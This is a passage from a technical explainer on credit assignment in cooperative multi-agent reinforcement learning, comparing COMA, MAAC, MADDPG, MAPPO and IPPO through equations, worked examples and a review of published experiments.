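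Here $o$ and $a$ are all the agents' observations and actions at one stored step, $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, and $o'$ is what the agents observed next. The bars mark target networks, which MAAC keeps for the policies as well as the critics. After each round of updates, the target networks move 0.5% of the way towards the current networks. COMA instead replaces its target network all at once.

With eight agents, each stored step produces eight prediction errors, all of which adjust the shared matrices. Learning to match one rover to its tower can therefore help the critics match the other rovers to theirs. Training adjusts the attention weights only to reduce these errors, without labels showing which teammates matter.

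The term with $\alpha$ in the target comes from soft actor-critic, a method for single agents that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, developed to reuse stored experience without the instability of earlier methods. One of those methods was DDPG, the basis of MADDPG. Soft actor-critic rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied as well as for doing the task. For one agent, the objective is

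$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big],$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the policy is. It is zero when the agent always picks the same action and highest when it picks all actions equally often. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward.

Iqbal and Sha include the entropy term to encourage exploration and keep the policies from settling too early on a poor choice. They set the temperature $\alpha$ to 0.01. An agent that chooses at random among five actions has an entropy of about 1.61, so it earns a bonus of only 0.016 per step. For fixed Q-values, the best policy under this objective makes each action's probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. If two actions' Q-values differ by 0.01, the better action is about 2.7 times as likely. If they differ by 0.1, it is about 22,000 times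 as likely. The bonus therefore keeps an agent trying several actions only when their estimated values are nearly equal.

Each agent's policy then follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\,\big(Q_i(o, a) - b(o, a_{-i}) - \alpha \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\big)\big],$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. This is the usual actor-critic update with a baseline $b$, plus a term that favours actions the agent rarely takes.

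### Why every agent's action is redrawn

When MAAC updates the agents' policies, it takes observations from a replay buffer of up to a million steps and samples new actions from every agent's current policy. MADDPG samples a new action only for the agent it is updating and takes the teammates' actions from the buffer.

Old actions can make an update change a policy in the wrong direction. In the box example, suppose the team loses 5 points when only one agent lifts, and B lifted 20% of the time early in training but now lifts 80% of the time. Against B's old behaviour, A's lifting is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 on average, and not lifting is worth −1, because B sometimes lifts alone. An update that uses those old actions therefore makes A less likely to lift. Against B's current behaviour, lifting is worth +7 and not lifting is worth −4, so A should lift more.

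Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, describe this as a case of relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent settles on an action that works well with arbitrary teammates rather than with its actual ones. They tested MADDPG on a game where two agents could reach a high reward only by moving together along a narrow path. The original version quickly got stuck, while a version with redrawn actions consistently found the best solution. That version also updated both agents' policies jointly, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from redrawing the actions. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) used Iqbal and Sha's correction in all its versions of MADDPG.

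The critic's update still has to use the stored actions, because those actions produced the stored rewards. If the current policies choose combinations of actions that rarely appear in the buffer, the critic has to extrapolate. Redrawing actions from the current policies also can't help if agent B still rarely lifts, because lifting is then a bad choice for agent A until B's policy changes.

### COMA's baseline inside MAAC

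The baseline $b$ in MAAC's update is COMA's counterfactual baseline, except that each agent has its own Q-value and the critic takes all the agents' observations instead of the state.

In the critic described so far, agent $i$'s encoding includes its own action, so averaging over its possible actions would require running the critic once for each action. Iqbal and Sha avoid this by removing the action from the agent's own encoding, which becomes $e_i = g_i^o(o_i)$, and giving $f_i$ one output for each action the agent could take. The other agents' encodings still include their actions. One pass then gives all the Q-values needed for the average, as in COMA. For continuous actions, Iqbal and Sha suggest estimating the average from samples or training a separate output that takes only the other agents' actions.

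This change also means that the attention weights can't depend on agent $i$'s action. If a defender is choosing between marking an attacker and chasing the ball, the critic uses the same summary of the other players to evaluate both options. The summary must therefore contain the information needed for either one, which is another reason to use several attention heads.

MADDPG has no counterfactual baseline. Each agent adjusts its action in the direction that increases its critic's estimate, with the other agents' actions held fixed. This update isolates the effect of a small change in one agent's action, although Foerster and colleagues write that MADDPG does not address credit assignment among agents.

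| | COMA | MADDPG | MAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | One for all agents | A separate one for each agent | One for each agent, with shared attention matrices |
| Information about teammates | Joined together | Joined together | Weighted sum |
| Experience | Current policies only | Replay buffer | Replay buffer |
| Teammates' actions in the actor's update | As played | As stored | Redrawn from current policies |
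| Counterfactual baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rewards | One for the whole team | Shared or individual | Shared or individual |

COMA and MAAC use counterfactuals in the same way, but they differ in the critic, the training algorithm and the rewards they allow. Any of these differences could cause a difference in their scores. Iqbal and Sha also built versions of COMA and MADDPG that use soft actor-critic, to compare the critics more fairly.

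### An attention weight is not a share of credit

A weight of 0.79 does not mean that an agent deserves 79% of the credit. Suppose a third agent, C, can see whether B is in position to lift the box, but C's actions don't affect the result. C's observation helps predict whether A's lift will succeed, so A's critic may learn to give C a weight of 0.79. C still deserves no credit, and with an exact critic, its advantage is always zero because C's Q-value is the same for all its actions.

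The attention weights affect the estimate of $Q_i$, and the baseline turns the estimates into credit. Agent $i$'s credit comes from changing agent $i$'s action, whatever weights its critic gives to other agents. Because the weights can't be negative, they don't show whether a teammate helped or hindered. Even a large weight may have little effect if the value vector it multiplies is close to zero.

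Research on language models gives another reason to interpret attention weights cautiously. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reported that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of an input's importance, and that shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. According to *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can explain predictions faithfully in some cases. The 2022 paper adds that a faithful explanation must also show whether an input pushed the prediction up or down. These studies did not examine multi-agent critics, but MAAC calculates its weights in much the same way.

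Using attention to assign credit takes an extra step. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kapoor, Freed et al., 2024) uses attention to find which agents' rewards an action can affect. If agent $j$ has zero weight in the critic that predicts agent $i$'s rewards, $j$'s action has no effect on that prediction, so $j$'s update can leave out $i$'s rewards. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so Kapoor and colleagues tried two methods, and scaling each term by its weight worked better than ignoring weights below a small threshold.

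Kapoor and colleagues' reasoning would not apply directly to MAAC, because they calculate the weights from the agents' states alone, whereas MAAC's keys also depend on the teammates' actions. A teammate with almost no weight in MAAC might have had a large one if it had acted differently, so a weight near zero doesn't show that its choice of action was irrelevant.

Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use attention to choose which agents' actions the baseline averages over. Their experiments also separate the effects of attention and the baseline. On a StarCraft map with five marines against six, an attention critic won 79% of battles with a shared baseline but 0.9% with COMA's baseline, the same as their version of COMA without attention. This shows that an attention critic can't make up for a failing baseline,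 though it doesn't explain why COMA's baseline did so badly there.

The same issue comes up in assigning credit over time. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) criticises methods that derive credit from learned sequence models, including ones that use attention weights, because they confuse an action's influence with luck. In one of the paper's tests, a coin flip decided the reward regardless of the agent's last action. Of the methods tested, only the ordinary advantage and the paper's own method correctly gave that action zero credit.

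### Individual rewards and different actions

Since each agent has its own Q-value, MAAC can use individual rewards wherever they exist. In another of Iqbal and Sha's tasks, agents share a reward for delivering treasure, but those that collect it also lose points individually when they collide with each other, so this penalty doesn't need to be divided among the agents.

The disadvantage is that each agent then maximises its own return. An agent that steps aside so that two others don't collide gets no reward for it, even though the team does better. The counterfactual baseline can't correct this, because it measures only the effect of an agent's action on that agent's own return. Kapoor and colleagues avoid the problem by having every agent maximise the sum of all the agents' rewards.

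Separate output networks also let agents have different sets of actions. COMA's single critic has one set of outputs for all agents, which suits a team of marines that all have the same commands. In Rover-Tower, a rover chooses among five movements and a tower among five messages. Although both have five actions, a shared output would have to represent "move left" for a rover and a particular message for a tower.

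Iqbal and Sha acknowledge that a critic has less need to focus on particular agents when the whole team shares one reward. All the critics then predict the same future rewards, apart from each agent's own entropy bonus, so any teammate that affects the result is relevant to every critic. Attention may still help if only a few teammates affect what happens next, but the argument for it is stronger when small, changing groups earn separate rewards than when the whole team shares one, as in the tasks COMA was designed for.

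## The case for giving every agent the same advantage

COMA and MAAC are both designed to separate each agent's contribution from its teammates'. The rival view is that an agent needs no signal of its own, because ordinary training separates the contributions anyway if it is stable and averages over enough experience.

In the box example, A's shared advantage for lifting is +6 when B lifts too and −4 when B doesn't. B lifts 80% of the time, so the average is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = +4. COMA's advantage for the same action is +5 when B lifts and 0 when B doesn't, which also averages +4. When A doesn't lift, both averages are −4. B's choice doesn't depend on A's, so its influence on A's updates averages out over many rounds.

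The shared advantage isn't always noisier than COMA's, either. If each agent's only parameter is its log-odds of lifting, one update for A has a standard deviation of 1.4 with the shared advantage and 1.0 with COMA's, so the shared advantage needs about twice as many rounds for the same precision. For B, the standard deviation is 1.5 with the shared advantage and 1.9 with COMA's, so COMA needs more rounds. B seldom fails to lift, but when it fails while A is lifting, COMA gives it an advantage of −8, and these rare, large updates add noise. Larger teams make the shared advantage noisier, as in the coin game.

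### One value estimate for the team

The simplest method of this kind is MAA2C, or multi-agent advantage actor-critic. Like central-V in the COMA experiments, it uses a critic that estimates only the value of the current situation, and it gives every agent the same temporal-difference error as an advantage. The critic has a single output and doesn't need the teammates' actions as input, so it has much less to learn than COMA's.

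In the independent version, IA2C, each agent's critic receives only that agent's history. The agents still share the team reward, so their advantages differ only because their value estimates differ.

MAPPO and IPPO add the clipped updates of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used single-agent method. PPO collects a batch of games, makes several passes over it and then discards it. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that played those games, so PPO computes how much more or less likely each recorded action has become:

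$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid h_i)}.$$

It then adjusts the policy to increase

$$\min\big(\rho_i A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function limits the ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. Suppose A lifts half the time and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If lifting had a positive advantage in some round, that round pushes the probability of lifting up until it reaches 0.6 and then stops pushing. If the advantage was negative, the push downwards stops at 0.4. The minimum matters when earlier updates have moved the probability the wrong way: it then selects the unclipped term, so the round can still correct the mistake. Clipping doesn't strictly cap the change, because other rounds in the batch adjust the same network.

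Both methods usually compute the advantage by adding up temporal-difference errors over later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at each step. As in COMA's critic, $\lambda$ sets the balance between real rewards and the critic's estimates.

In some versions of MAPPO, the critic's estimates, and therefore the advantages, can differ between teammates because the critic also receives information specific to each agent, such as which actions are available to it. But the critic still doesn't compare the action an agent took with the alternatives.

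### Stable updates and large batches

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested an existing algorithm, PPO, rather than proposing a new one. They suspected that researchers had neglected PPO because they thought it needed too much experience, and because settings that suit a single agent often work badly for a team. They concluded that "properly configured PPO can be a competitive baseline" for cooperative tasks.

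Much of MAPPO's configuration concerns how much data to average over and how often to reuse it. MAPPO learned poor policies when the batch was below a critical size, but adding more data beyond that point brought little improvement and could waste experience. Splitting a batch into smaller pieces also hurt performance. On the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of battles between small armies, using each batch whole gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps, while splitting it into four failed on every map selected for that test. Fifteen passes over the same batch consistently led to worse policies than five or ten. These results fit the averaging argument well, since a large, undivided batch makes the teammates' influence cancel out.

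Clipping matters more with several learners because their policy changes multiply. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, five agents can together make a joint action about 2.5 times as likely before clipping takes effect for all of them, compared with about 1.3 times at 0.05. Yu and colleagues found that values of 0.2, a common choice for single agents, and above often gave worse final policies. With 0.05, agents learned more slowly but more steadily. They suggest that clipping limits how fast each agent's teammates change, though they didn't measure this directly.

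Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested the same idea on IPPO. Without clipping, IPPO is close to the independent actor-critic that did badly in the COMA experiments, and it did badly on all six maps they tried. Lowering its learning rate didn't fix this, so clipping must do more than slow learning down. They hypothesise that clipping reduces the instability caused by teammates' changing policies, "rendering fundamental theoretical limitations less important to practical performance".

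Neither team tested whether PPO does better with COMA's baseline. Their results show that agents can do well on these tasks without individual credit, but not whether individual credit would have helped a method that was already stable.

They also disagree about the centralised critic. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that giving IPPO's critics the full state made it substantially worse on several hard maps, whereas Yu and colleagues found little difference between MAPPO and IPPO. The critics' inputs may explain this. The state supplied by the game leaves out details such as an agent's identity and available actions, and Yu and colleagues got better results on hard maps when they added the agent's own observation to that state. Joining all the agents' observations worked poorly, especially in large teams. *Is MAPPO All You Need in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) again reports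 better StarCraft results for IPPO, but adds that global information can improve IPPO's training too. In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards but their own, the centralised critic made a clear difference with five players but no real difference with two.

### The same update on average

IPPO's success is less surprising given a result by Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that, once the critics are exact, a centralised critic and a set of local ones give the actors the same update on average. The centralised critic here uses all the agents' histories, and the local critic for agent $i$ uses only that agent's. The two are related by

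$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big].$$

An exact local critic has already averaged over everything the teammates might have seen and done. With a centralised critic, this averaging happens later, over many actor updates. In the box example, A's local Q-value for lifting is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Subtracting the average reward of 4 gives an advantage of +4 in every round.

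It follows that a centralised critic doesn't, in theory, lead decentralised agents to better joint behaviour. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and receive a shared reward:

| | Agent 1: first | Agent 1: second | Agent 1: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: first** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: second** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: third** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

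The reward is highest when both agents choose their first action. But if the agents start by choosing at random, the first action earns an average of −6.3 for either agent, while the third earns 3.7 for agent 1 and 1.7 for agent 2. A centralised critic soon learns the correct value of 11 for the best pair of actions, but each agent's update still averages over its partner's actions, so both agents move towards their third action. In 50 runs with each kind of critic, the agents ended up with the reward of 5, whereas a single controller choosing both actions always found the 11. COMA's baseline doesn't solve this problem because it leaves the average update unchanged.

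### More information, more noise

Lyu and colleagues also proved that updates from an exact centralised critic are at least as noisy as those from exact local critics. Apart from a constant factor, the extra variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \rVert^2\big].$$

The variance inside the expectation is how much the centralised Q-value varies when agent $i$'s own history and action stay the same. Part of that variation comes from the teammates' actions, as in the box example, and part from what they have observed. In an example from Lyu and colleagues' 2024 paper, two agents each see a random bit and try to guess the other's. The team gets 10 if both guess correctly, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. Neither agent has any information about the other's bit, so an exact local critic gives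 every guess a value of 0. The centralised critic receives both bits, and its Q-values have a variance of 50, but this variation can't help an agent that will never see the other's bit.

The theorem compares Q-values without COMA's baseline, but the same reasoning applies with the baseline. The counterfactual advantage equals the local advantage when averaged over what the teammates might have seen and done, so it can't be less noisy than the local one. In the box example, replacing COMA's advantage with an exact local advantage would reduce the standard deviation of A's update from 1.0 to 0 and that of B's update from 1.9 to 1.2.

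IA2C and IPPO don't get the full benefit, because they compute their advantages from the reward the team received rather than from a local Q-value. In a one-round game like the box example, an exact value estimate gives them the same +6 or −4 as the shared advantage. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt that centralisation reduces noise, but it supports these two methods only indirectly.

### Critics that receive only the state

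A critic that receives the state instead of the histories has a worse problem, the bias that Amato illustrates with the tiger behind one of two doors. The actors choose by their histories, so their updates need the value of a joint action given those histories. State values provide it only if

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, \mathbf{a}) \mid \mathbf{h}\big],$$

and Lyu and colleagues prove that this equation can fail. A state's value averages over all the histories that lead to it, whether the agents have gathered a lot of information on the way or none.

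They calculate the error for the tiger game. Suppose both agents listen twice, each sound is right 85% of the time, and each agent then opens the door that seems safer. The state-only value of listening is −18.175 wherever the tiger is, largely because the agents often open different doors, which loses them 100 points. But if both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, it is 99.9% likely to be there, and opening the right-hand door together yields 19.93 on average. The state-only critic still assigns −18.175 to listening once more before opening that door. No weighting of the two states can correct this, because both have the same value.

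COMA's convergence lemma doesn't apply to agents that observe only part of the state, because it treats the team as one learner whose critic and policy use the same information. If the critic uses the state while the actors use histories, the average update may not follow the gradient of the team's return, so convergence to a local optimum is no longer guaranteed.

The bias does little harm in StarCraft, where distant units rarely affect what a unit should do next. When Lyu and colleagues ran COMA with different critics on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the state-only version did best in most scenarios. The bias even seems to have helped in a box-pushing task, though such a benefit can't be relied on. Agents with history-based critics settled for a nearby target worth 10 points, while those with a state-only critic learned to push the box to a farther one worth 100.

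Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the histories and the state when the nature of the task is unclear. Averaging $Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$ over the states that are possible given the histories recovers $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, so the bias disappears. In theory this critic produces the noisiest updates, because it adds variation in the state to variation in the teammates' histories. In their experiments it performed about as well as the others on most tasks, and usually better on complicated tasks or those where agents observed little. It clearly did best on a predator-and-prey task, especially late in training. Yu and colleagues had already found a similar approach by trial and error, combining the game's state with each agent's observation.

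### Why centralised values can be easier to learn

The critic that is noisiest in theory can do well in practice because the theorems assume exact critics, and some critics are much harder to learn than others. In the box example, A's local Q-value for lifting is 2 when B lifts 20% of the time and 8 when B lifts 80% of the time. The local critic has to estimate this changing average from rewards of 10 and 0, and its estimate is out of date whenever B's policy changes. For a centralised critic, the value of lifting together stays at 10, which it can learn in a few rounds. In longer games, centralised values change too, but the critic can at least distinguish a change in a teammate's action from chance.

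A local critic averages over teammates while learning values, so its estimates can be stale and biased. A centralised critic leaves this averaging to the actor's updates, which makes them noisier. Large batches reduce that noise, which may be one reason a centralised critic works well in MAPPO. Iqbal and Sha's use of attention also makes the most sense on this account.

The experiments don't show which drawback is greater. In both papers, Lyu and colleagues found that local and centralised history-based critics performed about equally on most tasks, including StarCraft. Where they differed, the local critics were usually steadier. With a centralised critic, agents in the tiger game stopped listening and opened an agreed door at once, which avoided the penalty for opening different doors, and two agents in a maze both took the longer path when they should have split up to cover more ground.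 In a task about catching a moving target, the centralised critic fell further behind on larger grids, as the theory suggests it would when teammates' observations vary more.

### Dividing the value instead of the advantage

Value decomposition is another way to divide credit, and its standard versions need no actors. Each agent learns a function $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ and, after training, picks the action with the highest value. During training, a formula combines the agents' values into one estimate for the team, and the error in that estimate adjusts them all. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, value decomposition networks (VDN) started the current line of work. They simply add the values up:

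$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

No such sum fits the box example exactly. If all four outcomes are equally common, the closest fit gives 7.5 when both agents lift, 2.5 when one does and −2.5 when neither does. Each estimate is off by 2.5, but both agents still choose to lift, and only their choices matter once training is over.

QMIX replaces the sum with a small network whose weights can't be negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. The agents' separate best choices are therefore also the best joint choice according to the team's estimate. The network can represent the box example exactly, but not the version in which lifting alone loses 5 points. In that version, A's lifting raises the team's reward if B lifts and lowers it if B doesn't, but QMIX must rank A's actions the same way whatever B does.

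An agent's $Q_i$ only has to produce the right total when combined with the others, so it need not estimate any expected return. It therefore doesn't measure what the agent contributed, whereas COMA's advantage is meant to. Some later methods combine the two approaches. DOP, for example, uses a critic that is a weighted sum of local Q-values and trains each actor on its own agent's term in the sum.

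## What direct comparisons of COMA and MAAC found

Experiments are needed to determine whether MAAC's critic improves on COMA's. The most detailed test is still the one Iqbal and Sha published with MAAC, and few later studies have tested both methods on the same tasks.

### Three tasks with different rewards

The tasks all come from the multi-agent particle environments, simple two-dimensional worlds that Mordatch and Abbeel introduced and Lowe and colleagues extended. Agents move up, down, left or right, or stay put. A basic physics engine gives them momentum, so they can't change direction instantly. Control and perception are otherwise easy, so the main difficulty is the interaction between agents.

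In Cooperative Navigation, also called Spread, the agents must cover a set of landmarks and share one reward. *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this reward as minus the sum of the distances between each landmark and its nearest agent. If the nearest agents are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 away from three landmarks, every agent receives −1.6. Any agent can cover any landmark, so the agents have to avoid choosing the same one.

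Cooperative Treasure Collection mixes shared and individual rewards. Six hunters collect coloured treasure and take it to whichever of two "bank" agents has the same colour. Each collected treasure reappears at a random place. All the hunters receive a reward when one of them collects treasure, and all eight agents receive one when a hunter delivers it. A collision between hunters penalises only the hunters involved.

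In Rover-Tower, each of the four random pairs of rover and tower has its own reward, which the other pairs don't affect. A pair loses points in proportion to the rover's distance from its destination. The five available messages have no fixed meaning, so the tower has to learn which to send while the rover learns how to respond.

### Seven methods under similar conditions

Iqbal and Sha compared MAAC with COMA and MADDPG, and with DDPG, in which each agent learns alone. DDPG and MADDPG need continuous actions, so Iqbal and Sha adapted both with Gumbel-Softmax, which approximates a discrete choice with a continuous one.

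They also built three controls. COMA+SAC and MADDPG+SAC keep the original methods' critics but train them with soft actor-critic, as MAAC does. The third is MAAC with uniform attention, which gives every teammate the same weight (one seventh each in a team of eight).

Without the soft actor-critic versions, the experiment would largely have compared training algorithms. MAAC makes four updates for every 100 new steps of experience, and each update draws 1,024 steps from the replay buffer, so MAAC uses each step about 40 times on average. COMA can't reuse experience in this way.

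Each method was trained six times with different random seeds, and all methods had roughly the same total number of parameters. COMA's single critic can therefore be as large as all of MAAC's critics together, while in MADDPG the same total is split among one critic per agent. Iqbal and Sha tuned the settings for each training algorithm and used the same settings for every critic trained with it. COMA+SAC and MAAC therefore shared settings, although the best settings for one critic may not be the best for the other.

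COMA+SAC also lacks COMA's mixture of short and long targets, because soft actor-critic uses only one-step targets. That mixture mattered more than any other setting when Foerster and colleagues trained their critic. A poor result for COMA+SAC is therefore evidence about COMA's type of critic under a different training algorithm, and only indirectly about COMA.

All four methods based on soft actor-critic, even MADDPG+SAC, use the counterfactual baseline, so comparing them can show which critic works best but not whether the baseline helps.

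### Results on the three tasks

The paper gives exact scores only for Cooperative Navigation, where a score closer to zero is better:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| MAAC | −1.74 ± 0.05 |
| MAAC with uniform attention | −1.76 ± 0.05 |
| COMA+SAC | −1.89 ± 0.07 |
| MADDPG+SAC | −2.09 ± 0.12 |

If the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, as in the paper's charts, MAAC's lead of 0.15 over COMA+SAC is larger than chance would explain. Learned attention contributes little to that lead, because uniform attention already leads COMA+SAC by 0.13 and the remaining 0.02 is well within the noise. Most of the lead must come from other differences between the two methods, which the experiment doesn't separate: the number of critics, MAAC's shared training and the form of the inputs.

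The original COMA has no score in this table either, even though Cooperative Navigation is the only one of the three tasks with the fully shared reward that COMA was designed for.

For the other two tasks, Iqbal and Sha present charts and describe the results as follows:

| Method | Treasure Collection | Rover-Tower |
|---|---|---|
| MAAC | Good | Good |
| MAAC with uniform attention | Close to MAAC | Poor |
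| COMA and COMA+SAC | Poor | Poor |
| MADDPG and MADDPG+SAC | Poor | Good |
| DDPG | Surprisingly good | Very poor |

COMA's poor results on Rover-Tower are probably weak evidence about the value of counterfactual credit. MADDPG+SAC did well with the same baseline and also concatenates its inputs, but it has a separate critic for each agent. The single critic is therefore the more likely cause of COMA+SAC's failure. Iqbal and Sha similarly argue that using one network to predict every agent's Q-values suits teams with a common reward and similar actions, whereas Rover-Tower has four separate rewards and two kinds of agent.

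COMA had the same difficulty in a robot exploration task. *Efficient Multi-robot Exploration via Multi-head Attention-based Cooperation Strategy* (2019) tested four agents with individual rewards. COMA's agents explored 78% of the area, compared with 92% for MADDPG and 95% for the paper's own attention-based method. The paper also attributes the difficulty to COMA's single critic.

Rover-Tower is the only task on which learned attention clearly did better than uniform attention. Averaging gives a rover's partner tower the same weight as each of the six irrelevant agents, so the critic can't single out the tower's information. But MADDPG's critics, which have no attention mechanism, also handled eight agents. They keep each teammate's information in a separate part of the input, so the network can still learn which part to use. With eight agents, then, the result shows that a critic that pools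 its teammates' information needs to weight some teammates more than others, but not that attention works better than concatenating the inputs.

Treasure Collection may hardly need a centralised critic. DDPG has none and still did surprisingly well, which Iqbal and Sha attribute to each agent's own observation containing enough information to predict its rewards. *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also found independent DDPG competitive on Cooperative Navigation and a predator-and-prey task, and suggests that the particle environments may be too easy to test credit assignment. In *Improving Coordination in Small-Scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning through Memory-driven Communication* (2019), MAAC, MADDPG and three other methods performed very similarly on Cooperative Navigation, so MAAC's lead over MADDPG+SAC on that task may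 depend on the details of the set-up.

### Larger teams

Iqbal and Sha then varied the number of agents. In Treasure Collection, with rewards scaled by the range attained in the task, MAAC outperformed MADDPG+SAC by 17% with four agents, 98% with eight and 208% with twelve.

This supports Iqbal and Sha's argument that joined inputs become harder to use as a team grows, especially in a task where each agent observes a lot. But the percentages may exaggerate the trend, because the same lead gives a larger percentage when the competing method's score is low. A 30-point lead is a 50% improvement on a score of 60 and a 200% improvement on a score of 15. Iqbal and Sha also give no confidence intervals for these percentages.

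Their choice of baseline is puzzling too. They call MADDPG+SAC the next best baseline on Treasure Collection, but they also report that it did badly there and that DDPG did surprisingly well. Each DDPG critic receives only its own agent's observation. Because agents see one another's positions, that observation gets longer as agents are added, but much more slowly than the combined observations of all agents. DDPG would therefore have been an informative comparison at twelve agents.

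The scaling test on Rover-Tower is easier to interpret, because a pair can earn the same rewards however many other pairs there are. MAAC's average reward didn't fall as the number of agents increased, while MADDPG+SAC's fell even though it had done well with eight agents. Each additional pair gives the critics more information that is irrelevant to the existing pairs, which is the situation MAAC was designed for. This is the paper's strongest evidence for the attention critic.

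Neither scaling test included COMA or uniform attention. The omission of uniform attention matters most in Treasure Collection, where uniform attention did about as well as learned attention with eight agents. Both produce a fixed-length summary of the teammates' information, so MAAC's growing lead there could come from using such a summary rather than from learning which teammates to attend to.

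### Where the attention went

To check what the critic had learned, Iqbal and Sha paired one rover with a tower and plotted the rover's attention weights. The critic put a high weight on the paired tower and almost none on the other rovers. When they changed the pairing, the weight moved to the new partner. The critic learned to attend to the partner only by learning to predict the rover's rewards.

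Iqbal and Sha also used entropy to measure how widely each of the four attention heads spread its weight. Entropy ranges from 0, when a head puts all its weight on one of seven teammates, to about 1.95, when it spreads its weight evenly. In Rover-Tower, each rover's critic relied on a different combination of heads. In Treasure Collection, the agents used the heads in similar ways, which they expected because the agents share most of their rewards.

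The attention plots are consistent with the scores, since attention is selective in Rover-Tower, where uniform attention fails. Knowing each agent's partner also gives an independent way to check the weights. A similar plot would be much harder to judge in the other two tasks, because they have no single correct teammate for each agent.

### Other papers that ran both methods

*F2A2* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2020) tested COMA, MAAC and MADDPG on Treasure Collection, Rover-Tower and three StarCraft II maps: three marines against three (3m), eight against eight (8m), and two stalkers and three zealots on each side (2s3z). Each method had ten runs, and the charts show 95% confidence intervals.

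For the particle tasks, Li and colleagues adopted most of Iqbal and Sha's settings, including the replay buffer size, the learning rate and the four attention heads. COMA learned from only the latest 1,024 steps, while MAAC could learn from up to a million. In StarCraft, all the actors had a memory of earlier observations, and the whole team shared a reward for damage, kills and victory. The StarCraft maps therefore fit COMA's assumptions much better than Rover-Tower does.

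However, Li and colleagues were testing a way to train agents without a central controller by having each agent estimate its teammates' policies. They compared each centralised method with its own decentralised version and concluded that the decentralised versions did as well or better. They published learning curves but no table of scores, and did not discuss how COMA compared with MAAC. They took the environments from the original papers' code, but this doesn't show who wrote the code for the baselines.

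Li and colleagues found larger differences between the decentralised and centralised versions in Rover-Tower than in Treasure Collection. They suggest that agents interact less in Rover-Tower, so a critic that takes too much account of the other agents can overfit to their behaviour. Estimating the teammates' policies may help because it makes the critic partly ignore the teammates. If this is right, MAAC's attention does not fully solve the problem of irrelevant information.

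*Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared DOP with both COMA and MAAC, but on different tasks. It tested COMA on StarCraft, with settings already tuned for that benchmark, and MAAC on two particle tasks alongside MADDPG. A caption lists COMA and MAAC as the baselines on the particle tasks, but the text lists MADDPG and MAAC, so the caption is probably a mistake.

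In the first particle task, Aggregation, five agents had to gather at one landmark. They received 10 points if all of them arrived and −10 if they ran out of time. In the second, Mill, ten agents had to push a millstone clockwise until it turned fast enough. Over twelve runs, DOP did better than MADDPG and MAAC on both tasks. In Aggregation, MADDPG and MAAC found successful arrangements but soon lost them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to critics that evaluate all the agents' actions together. As long as one agent is missing, the value is negative even for those that have arrived.

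That explanation fits MADDPG better than MAAC. The counterfactual baseline is meant to cancel the effect of a missing teammate and so protect an agent that has already arrived. Yet Wang and colleagues describe MAAC as a deterministic method that leaves credit assignment "largely untouched", whereas Iqbal and Sha's original has stochastic policies and uses COMA's baseline. Iqbal and Sha also tested MAAC only with discrete actions, while Aggregation and Mill have continuous actions. Wang and colleagues must therefore have used an adapted version, and its results may not apply to the original.

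Su and Lu (2021), in *Divergence-Regularized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, come closer to a direct comparison. They tested five methods, including COMA and MAAC, with and without a penalty that discourages each policy from moving too far from its previous version. The tasks were a small artificial game and five StarCraft maps. COMA hardly won any battles on the maps 3s5z and MMM2 either way. MAAC hardly won any on MMM2 but did better on 3s5z.

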